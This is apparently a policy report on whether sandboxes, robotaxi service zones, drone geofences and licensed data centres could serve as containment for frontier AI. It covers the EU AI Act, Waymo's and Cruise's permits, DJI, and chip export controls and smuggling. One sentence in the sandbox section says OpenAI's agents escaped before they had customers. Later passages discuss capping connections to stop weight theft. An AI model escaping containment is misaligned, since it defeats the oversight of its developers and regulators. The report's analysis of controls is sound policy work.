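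A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it should be supervising. A sandbox could lead to this because the regulator's staff help the firm design its test, the regulator counts a launch as a success for its own programme, and the same authority then decides whether to lift the restrictions. Germany's financial supervisors decided against a sandbox partly because they feared conflicts of interest. Morocco's central bank also declined, because it believed it should regulate institutions fairly and not make individual arrangements. Neither case shows that capture has happened. The FCA's high refusal rate is only weak evidence against capture in Britain, because the usual reasons for refusal have little to do with risk.

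Another weakness is that a company can leave a voluntary scheme when a review would delay its plans, as happened in an early case involving AI. Upstart, an American lending company, used machine learning and data such as education and job history to judge borrowers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reviewed the model for unfair discrimination and gave the company a no-action letter, similar to the FCA's. According to the World Bank, the model approved 27% more borrowers than traditional models did, at interest rates 16% lower. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables. When the bureau said it needed time to review them, the company asked to end the arrangement so that it could go ahead without waiting. Other AI companies may often face the same choice, because they change their products frequently.

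### Sandboxes under the EU AI Act

The European Union wrote sandboxes into its AI Act, the 2024 law that sets stricter duties for AI systems with riskier uses. Articles 57 to 61 cover the sandboxes and a related route for testing on real people. A firm that volunteers to take part agrees on a plan with a national authority and may then develop, train and test its system for a limited time, in real-world conditions where appropriate. The authority helps the firm identify risks and work out what the Act requires. Afterwards the firm gets a report that it can use to speed up the formal assessment high-risk systems need before sale.

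Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets a firm in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose if it is building a system in the public interest, for instance in health care or energy. Firms do not have this permission outside the sandbox. The firm must keep the data in an isolated environment that only authorised people can enter, and delete it at the end. These rules confine the data but not the AI system.

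The sandbox mainly protects firms from fines. Article 57, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, bars authorities from fining a firm for breaching the Act if the firm follows their guidance, keeps to the agreed plan and acts in good faith. The protection covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. As in Britain, the firm remains liable for damage, so anyone the system injures can still claim compensation.

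The authority also keeps its ordinary supervisory powers. If it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm must reduce that risk. If no effective remedy is possible, the authority can suspend the test or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must then tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act let a firm test some high-risk systems on real people without entering a sandbox. The firm needs approval from the market surveillance authority and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six months, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Act also does not regulate most laboratory research, so firms have a fairly good alternative to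 the sandbox.

The sandboxes have been slow to appear. Each member state was supposed to have at least one, alone or with others, by 2 August 2026. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by Marcelin for the European Parliament's research service, reports a count from August 2025 in which only Spain's was running. Five countries were setting one up, four said they intended to, and sixteen had not announced any plans. The Spanish sandbox began with twelve high-risk systems, and in December 2025 the authority used the experience to publish guidance for other firms. The guidance is a useful result, but twelve systems are too few to show much about how often things go wrong.

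The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved the deadline for opening national sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The regulation also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will therefore have four months before the duties begin, which is shorter than a typical British test. The original plan left no gap, because both dates fell on the same day. Until December 2027, protection from fines for breaking the high-risk rules has little value because those rules do not yet apply.

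The amendments also allow, but do not oblige, the AI Office to open a sandbox at EU level. The amended article, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, limits this sandbox to systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly products that a company builds on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, which would include the chatbots and agents of the large AI developers. Small and medium-sized companies have priority, so the developers of the most capable models would come after them. An EU-level sandbox could at least avoid one problem that Marcelin raises about the national ones, that firms may pick the country with the least demanding authority.

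### American and British schemes

The American schemes go further than the EU's in suspending rules. Utah has run a sandbox since 2024, and a Texas law creating another took effect in January 2026. Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, a bill to create a federal version, in September 2025. The following month, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab to let firms in several sectors test AI under temporarily modified rules.

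| Scheme | Who grants relief | What the firm gets | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authority or AI Office | No fines under the Act if it follows the plan and guidance | Depends on the plan |
| Utah | State Office of AI Policy | Reduced penalties or relief from state rules | 12 months, extendable |
| Texas | State Department of Information Resources | Relief from state licences and some other rules, but not from the AI law's core bans | 36 months, extendable |
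| SANDBOX Act (proposal) | White House science office, with federal agencies | Waiver or change of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Government and sector regulators | Temporary changes to sector rules | Not fixed in the 2025 proposal |

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that allows the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines using AI, without a doctor approving each renewal. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software could act alone. Like robotaxi permits, the agreement gives the software more freedom as evidence accumulates. This approach should work reasonably well for ordinary errors, because a mistake affects one patient and a reviewing doctor can often spot it. It would be less likely to reveal a rare error, such as one that affects one patient in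 10,000.

The FCA also has a sandbox for AI, the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data, software and powerful computing to test their products. It mainly provides shared testing resources rather than exemptions from rules. It attracted 132 applications and supported 23 firms in its first cohort.

### Loosening rules and containing hazards

Regulators borrowed the word "sandbox" from computing, where it means an isolated environment in which engineers can run suspicious code without endangering the rest of the machine, but they mostly use it for a different purpose. Unlike a biosafety laboratory, which adds rules to contain a hazard, a regulatory sandbox relaxes, within limits, some of the existing rules that are keeping a product off the market, so that the product can launch sooner.

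Regulatory sandboxes differ most clearly from level-4 laboratories in what counts as success. The FCA was pleased that about 90% of the firms that completed the first round of tests were heading for the wider market, whereas a level-4 laboratory is meant to keep its organisms from getting out.

Sandboxes and containment also differ in what happens if nobody makes a decision. A sandbox test has an end date, and the firm and its investors are counting on the firm leaving the sandbox. Containment continues until someone shows that it is no longer necessary. After Asilomar, for example, scientists had to produce evidence before NIH relaxed the recombinant DNA rules.

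Fintech start-ups apply to sandboxes because the normal rules are a burden and the sandbox relaxes them. Frontier developers mostly do not need a licence to release a general-purpose model, so a sandbox has fewer rules to relax and they have little reason to volunteer. Regulatory relief could attract companies that use AI in medicine or lending, where strict rules already exist, but it would do little to attract the developers a containment scheme most needs, whose models are dangerous in ways that no rule yet covers.

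People who call for an AI sandbox may therefore want nearly opposite things, either a temporary exemption from state law or a sealed facility where a model must stay until it passes its tests. A scheme can combine the two, as the automated-advice test did when it relaxed the licence but held back the advice until a human had checked it. But a law that only grants waivers does not add any confinement.

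### Whether a cap on customers limits the harm

The original Australian scheme allowed up to 100 retail customers, each with at most A$50,000 of exposure. Together these caps came to A$5 million, which was also the scheme's limit on total exposure, so the regulator knew in advance roughly how much customers could lose. A customer cap can work this way because the losses fall on the customers themselves and each has a limited amount at stake.

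If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers or build a biological weapon, the victims would be outside the sandbox. They would not have consented to the test, and their number would not depend on how many people were using the model. A cap of 100 users does not limit the damage if one user is enough to cause it.

A cap does reduce the chance that such a user gets in. Suppose one person in 100,000 would try to use the model for a serious attack. The chance of at least one attacker is about 1% among 1,000 users chosen at random, and above 99.99% among a million. The formula is the same as for leaks, with users in place of holders, and it suggests that a small trial is much safer than a general release.

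The assumption that users are chosen at random is weak, because people who want to misuse a model have a reason to apply. If 10,000 people, ten of them attackers, apply for the 1,000 places and the developer holds a lottery, the chance that at least one attacker gets in is about 65%, so the same cap loses most of its benefit. A sandbox that caps numbers without checking identities would therefore offer limited protection against misuse, which depends more on who the users are than on how many there are.

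Caps are more useful against accidents. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice in one in 5,000 conversations, halving the number of conversations halves the expected harm. Caps do nothing about a system that escapes before it has any customers, as OpenAI's agents did.

### What a sandbox for frontier models would need

A sandbox for frontier models would have to begin before customers use them. The FCA expects a firm to enter its sandbox with a working product, which is reasonable for a savings app because it cannot do much damage on the developer's own computers. A frontier model might do a lot of damage there, so supervision would need to cover internal use and at least some of the training.

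A sandbox for powerful AI would also need limits on what the model can do. Regulators could restrict its tools and internet access, or require a delay in which a person checks the output. Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which requires that a firm be able to reverse the system's decisions, is a good template. That rule would exclude many uses, however, because instructions a user has already read can't be taken back the way a bank can refund a payment. High-risk answers would therefore need a check before they reach the user.

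The FCA's requirement that firms be able to close every test at any point would rule out releasing a model's weights during the trial. Capital requirements would be harder to apply to AI. The company that guaranteed house sales could hold enough money to cover its promises, but no developer could plausibly hold enough to compensate the victims of a pandemic. The FCA's sandbox does not support tests of deposit-taking or insurance underwriting, because of their complexity and regulatory requirements. A frontier sandbox could likewise exclude a few capabilities completely instead of trying to find a safe number of users for them.

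The rules for leaving would probably be the most difficult part. A fixed six-month period would be too short for some real-world trials, and the developer could also replace the model under test within that time. Exit would have to depend on evidence the developer and regulator had agreed on beforehand, and a substantial change to the model would have to trigger a new review. Developers would then have the same motive as Upstart to withdraw. The scheme would keep them in only if the law made it compulsory for models above some capability level, which would make it closer to a licensing system than to a sandbox in the FCA's sense.

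A sandbox for frontier models would also require a very capable regulator. The World Bank notes that the FCA had nearly 100 staff working on fintech, though not all of them on the sandbox, and that many regulators elsewhere seriously underestimated the resources they would need. It warns that an under-resourced sandbox team can put consumers at risk. For frontier models, the team would need its own specialists and enough computing power to repeat the developer's tests. Otherwise it would have to rely on the developer's account of the results, and the developer would have the most to gain from leaving the sandbox quickly.

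## Robotaxis limited to approved areas

Robotaxis (driverless taxis) already operate under something like the exit rule that a regulatory sandbox for frontier models would need. In California, a robotaxi company may carry passengers only in areas and conditions the state has approved. The company can expand its territory by producing evidence of safety, and the state can shrink that territory if later evidence is unfavorable.

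### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a company has designed an automated vehicle to drive, including the roads, speeds, weather and area. The company proposes its own domain. A driverless permit in California covers a designated area "under conditions identified by the operator", according to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency. Early domains were cautious. California first allowed paid rides with a safety driver on board in February 2022. The two companies involved, Waymo (owned by Google's parent Alphabet) and Cruise (owned by General Motors), could not operate in heavy fog or heavy rain, according to Mondaq.

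Companies enforce these limits mostly through software. The company maps the streets in detail beforehand, the app refuses trips that start or end outside the service area, and the route planner keeps the car inside it. A company applying for a deployment permit in California also has to certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain. Weather limits are harder to enforce than geographic ones because conditions such as fog can change during a trip. The car or the company then has to notice the change and stop the trip safely.

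Remote staff help when a car meets something it can't interpret, such as a blocked street. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), these staff must meet training and licensing standards, and companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area temporarily, for instance around a fire, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

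### Permits from two agencies

California divides the permits between its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which judges whether the vehicles are safe on public roads, and its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. The table combines the DMV's 2026 rules with the steps in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Drivered and Driverless Pilot and Phase I Deployment Programs* (2024). It omits the parallel CPUC permits for passenger service with a safety driver.

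| Permit | What it allows | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DMV testing | Tests with a safety driver | Trained test drivers |
| DMV driverless testing | Tests with nobody at the wheel | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver |
| CPUC driverless pilot | Free rides for the public | 30 days of operation under the DMV permit, a map of the domain, a passenger safety plan |
| DMV deployment | Commercial use of the vehicles | Another 50,000 miles, driverless, and a safety case |
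| CPUC driverless deployment | Paid rides for the public | 30 days of operation under a DMV permit, the same map and safety plan, a formal filing with the commission |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the 2026 rules did not change the CPUC's separate requirements. The CPUC posts the approved domain of each paid driverless service on its page *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, so outsiders can check where the boundary is supposed to be.

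### From a Phoenix suburb to fifteen cities

Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in October 2020, in a few suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with wide streets and little rain. It received a California permit for free driverless rides in November 2022 and one for paid rides in San Francisco in August 2023, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. By early 2023 it had driven a million miles with no human driver. It first offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

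The area open to Waymo's robotaxis grew quickly in 2026. In August the CPUC approved the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento, and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. The DMV had approved the same areas the year before, and Waymo planned to enter them gradually (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). In October the company opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Later that month it added nearly 250 square miles across five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). By mid-November it was carrying passengers in 15 metropolitan areas, or 13 by another count.

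Waymo's service area grew from one set of suburbs to fifteen cities over about six years. The company usually tests in a new city first, then opens the service to some riders, and then to everyone. A permit often covers a larger area than the cars serve.

### How Waymo's cars compare with human drivers

The main evidence for this expansion comes from Waymo itself. Its latest comparison covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

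| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have been in about 58. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

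Waymo based its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It did not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything favours the human drivers.

There are good reasons to take this result seriously, even though Waymo has an interest in it. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, peer-reviewed journals have published the method, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The differences are also too large for a modest error in the benchmark to explain.

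The result is less informative about places outside the zone. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The size of Waymo's advantage also depends heavily on the local human drivers. Its injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is thus 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 71% lower in Phoenix. This variation is a decent argument for approving new cities one at a time.

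These rates also show how little the required test miles can prove. At the human benchmark rate for injury crashes, a driver would have about an 83% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one. A company whose cars had no serious crashes would need roughly 14 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their serious crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. The testing stages can catch gross faults, but most of the statistical evidence has to come from carrying passengers. California in effect accepted a small risk in a limited area to learn whether the cars would be safe in a larger one.

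### Recalls, school buses and closed lanes

The crash figures don't count dangerous driving that doesn't hit anyone. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Federal investigators are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

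Waymo had similar trouble on freeways. In May 2026 its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company accepted restrictions and made corrections. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026)). Six days later California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the order also cited a car that appeared to try to bypass a highway patrol traffic break, and that the ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

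Waymo then left freeways in its other markets too, although the order covered only California. The company had already halted freeway rides in the state once that year, as Potter points out in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, which its cars had entered eleven times. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), but it still had no final fix nine days after filing (Hale, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, 2026). The other recall concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision.

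These cars all failed inside the approved area, in conditions that a map doesn't show, so a geographic boundary alone would not have helped. The response was still fairly good, because the DMV acted before anyone was hurt and removed from the approved area only the roads where the problem occurred. On the day the ban became public, The Korea Daily's *Waymo San Diego* (2026) reported that Waymo was enlarging its San Diego service area by 80%. The weak point was the cars' return to freeways after May, which relied on corrections that turned out not to work.

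### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise lost its territory much faster than it had gained it. On 10 August 2023 the CPUC allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, over the city's objections. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the car's passenger. The DMV had Cruise halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night (Hull (2023)).

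On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise showed officials a video the next day that ended at the first stop, and did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October.

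On 24 October 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately and with no end date. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension applied in the meantime, and police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended permit. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, according to the DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Within days the company grounded its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

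The DMV could close Cruise's zone in a day, but it took 22 days to act, partly because it relied on the company for evidence. The case also shows that evidence about one operator is a poor guide to another. The CPUC widened the zone for Cruise and Waymo on the same day, and the city's objections look justified for Cruise but much less so for Waymo.

### DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese drone maker DJI gave up geographic limits that it had enforced for years. Its software, introduced in 2013, stopped customers from flying in places such as airports and the areas around prisons unless DJI unlocked the zone. DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January 2025 most of its drones in the United States would show these places as "enhanced warning zones". The app now warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly on. DJI had made the same change in parts of Europe a year earlier, and it began extending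 the change to all remaining countries in November 2025 (DJI, 2025).

In a reply to critics, DJI argued that aviation regulators hold the pilot responsible, and that none had required such blocking in more than a decade. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies instead on measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. The old system also hindered lawful flights, because a pilot with instant official approval still had to wait for DJI staff to review a separate request. This could delay rescue services. DJI said the change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk.

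Critics answered that the change made unlawful flights easier. Newsshooter's *DJI Drone Update Eliminates Geofencing, Allowing to Fly in Restricted Zones Unlawfully* mentions military bases and the White House. Several critics also pointed to a DJI drone that had just hit a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, but that collision happened before the change took effect, so it is better evidence that the old zones did not always keep drones out than that removing them was dangerous.

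DJI's complaint about delays seems fair. Its claim that the system had always been educational and "not an enforcement" tool is harder to accept, since the software blocked flights. The boundary annoyed DJI's customers and mostly benefited other people. DJI had adopted it voluntarily and didn't need a regulator's approval to remove it. Waymo can't drop its boundary in California without losing its permits.

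### Which conditions a general-purpose model meets

Robotaxi zones work reasonably well for three main reasons, and a general-purpose model shares only some of them.

A robotaxi in Phoenix cannot hit anyone in Boston, so a regulator can approve robotaxis in one city without endangering people in another. The victims of an AI model's misuse can be anywhere. A model's hazard is local only in special cases, such as when it only operates the machines in one warehouse. A general-purpose model also has no natural domain for a regulator to approve first.

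Robotaxi crashes are also easy to see and count. They leave damaged cars and police reports, and their rate per mile can be compared with that of human drivers. People who misuse an AI model try to hide it, and the harm may appear months later with no sign that AI was involved. Developers can count conversations, but this is a poorer measure of exposure than miles driven because one conversation may be about a recipe and another about a pathogen. More fundamentally, regulators can accept learning from robotaxi crashes because each one hurts only a few people, but nobody should wait for enough AI-assisted pandemics to estimate the risk statistically.

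The condition a model can meet is control by the operator. Waymo runs all its cars and could take them off freeways at once, much as a developer can restrict a model it hosts. The comparison is imperfect because passengers choose only a destination and have little reason to trick the car into leaving its zone, while some users try to get around a model's limits. A developer keeps less control over published weights than even DJI kept over the drones it had sold, since DJI could still restore the no-fly zones in an update, at least for pilots who install it.

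## Data centres licensed to hold export-controlled chips

A general-purpose model has no natural service area, but it runs on physical chips, and a government can ask where they are. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips by country. A company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, before it ships them to certain destinations. The requirement still applies after export, so a firm in Malaysia also needs a licence to resell one of these chips to China.

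BIS introduced these controls in October 2022 and extended them to more countries a year later. The strictest apply to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS explains the concern that these countries could use large amounts of computing power to develop weapons, spy through computer networks and spread disinformation. The controls have a narrower aim than AI safety in general, so a careless company in an approved country could run a dangerous model on licensed chips without violating them.

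### Approval in advance

Licensing every shipment separately is slow for a data centre that buys thousands of chips. In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a way for a foreign site to qualify once (*Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers*, 2024). The operator applies to become a Validated End User, and officials from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State review the application. If they approve it, BIS names the operator and its locations in the export regulations, and suppliers can then ship there without a new licence each time. BIS may also require on-site reviews and ask the host government for assurances.

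The Biden administration then set detailed conditions in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued on 15 January 2025, in its last week. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies had largely free access, China and other embargoed countries remained shut out, and more than 120 countries in between faced limits on computing power. The rule also limited where approved operators could build. Companies from allied countries that held the broadest approval could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied group, and at most 7% in any single country outside it. American companies with that approval had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

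BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, noting that the rule had never been enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes "most" of the rule as gone. According to Gayed's investor newsletter *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), BIS also removed the data-centre programme from the regulations, although that programme is older than the Diffusion Rule.

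### What an approved site had to promise

The 2025 conditions are still a useful and unusually detailed public example of what a government might ask of such a site. They make up BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, which were still in the federal code in August 2026 as Supplement No. 10 to Part 748.

| Area | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Building | No windows in the server area; guards patrolling at all hours, or intrusion sensors with a 15-minute response |
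| Chips | Tamper detection, a plan to prevent seizure, secure shipping, and a report to BIS within 30 days of any theft or loss in transit |
| Computer security | A strict US government standard for cloud services, with a yearly check by an accredited outside firm |
| Staff | Vetting of everyone with access; no unescorted access for people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country |
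| Ownership and suppliers | No ties to those countries' militaries, no control by their investors, no dependence on their advanced chips |
| Records | A count of the chips at each site every February and August; records kept for five years and open to BIS audits |
| Host government | An agreement with the United States, if the operator came from outside the allied group |

To prevent the theft of model weights, the guidelines required operators to store the weights of the most advanced models on dedicated machines and to cap each connection to those machines at the data rate it needed. If someone could copy all the weights out within six months at the capped rate, the connection had to go through a narrow and carefully reviewed interface. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, so most connections that serve customers would have needed this interface.

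Operators also needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced closed models for a company based outside the allied group, and they had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or the militaries of embargoed countries. They could still sell access to finished models, unless the United States imposed equivalent limits on computers within its borders.

BIS would have relied heavily on evidence from the operators, who counted their own chips. It could punish violations by withdrawing approval or refusing further licences, which is a serious threat to a company that needs more chips but a weaker one to a company that already has enough.

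### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an example of how approval works without the Diffusion Rule. On 15 May 2025, two days after BIS dropped the rule, the US and the UAE agreed on a technology cooperation framework. It includes a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

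On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries, which made it easier to export many sensitive goods there. Advanced chips still need a licence unless the recipient and every end user are on a list of approved entities. The list includes local subsidiaries of certain large American cloud companies and UAE government agencies, a category that does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Two Emirati AI companies are also on the list, but their approval lapses on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise or they "become US companies" by then, a phrase the rule does not define.

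Outsiders can therefore see who may receive the chips and for how long, but they can see much less of the security conditions. BIS cites the UAE's commitments to protect American technology from diversion and misuse, and Morgan Lewis mentions that some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet physical security, cybersecurity and anti-diversion requirements attached to earlier approvals. Those requirements seem to be terms for particular companies rather than published rules. Outsiders can't check whether guards in Abu Dhabi must arrive within 15 minutes or whether they would, though anyone can compare a robotaxi's route with its approved map.

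This approach may spread to other partner countries. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template, and a senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that the government no longer planned to replace the Diffusion Rule.

### Smuggling

Secure sites do little good if chips can reach China by other routes, and a large number have. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Other chips are converted to H100s by speed. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI computing power. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 660,000 would need a little over 0.9 gigawatts, or most of the power capacity of the first stage in Abu Dhabi.

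Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts with the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of grey-market sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (a few hundred to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000. The final figure is a weighted average that favours the first estimate, although averaging two lopsided distributions pushes the median up.

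The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that journalists and investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. The total would be eight times as large if they had detected 10% as it would be if they had detected 80%. The central guess of 25% is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply to chip smuggling. Averaging the two methods also produces a narrower range than either gives alone. The narrower range would be fully justified only if the methods had independent errors, but both use some of the same news reports, so the real range is probably wider. The analyst Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk reached a similar total of 452,000, but he and Epoch AI both built on an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

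About 90% of the alleged total comes from two cases. In the larger one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million worth that reached China, in April and May 2025, but Epoch AI infers from other passages that prosecutors believe at least half of the diverted chips got there. The other prosecutions on Epoch AI's list are far smaller. A plea deal in the Hao Global case covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, and the ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor cases involve roughly 1,600 H100s and 400 older chips.

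The second large case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's data centres found about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly diverted, but allows that none may have been. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a quarrel with China. If so, the boundary was weak here partly because the agency in charge of it also had a diplomatic reason not to enforce it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in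 November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The criminal investigation continues.

C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched documents for evidence of smuggling and did not estimate a total. It found Chinese government records showing that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data from 2023 to 2025. These went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS also reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have links to China. The purchases and shipments total about $15 million, a tiny fraction of what Epoch AI's estimate implies, but C4ADS counted only chips that the documents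 explicitly mention. Its findings are good evidence that the smuggling routes exist, but they give little indication of how much passes through them.

### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could more simply rent the chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, so the company could lawfully train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully buy, and keep the model. Megaspeed's business was renting out chips in this way. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate does not include any of this rented capacity.

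BIS narrowed this option in the same rule that ended the Diffusion Rule. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in an embargoed country or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, which is roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that already rent out more than this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports the shipments.

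The rule will be hard to enforce in some cases. It depends on what the exporter or data centre knows, so a customer can try to hide behind a shell company. It also exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and BIS may find it hard to verify that a large customer is using its chips only for such systems. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could stay below it by renting several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. This would be awkward for training a frontier model, which needs closely connected chips, but would work well for running a finished one.

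The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) says that BIS has not entirely abandoned its older position. The new licence covers the supply of chips to the data centre. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would extend export controls to remote access itself. By mid-November 2026 it had passed the House but was not yet law. A separate proposal, the Cloud Security Act, is much weaker. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

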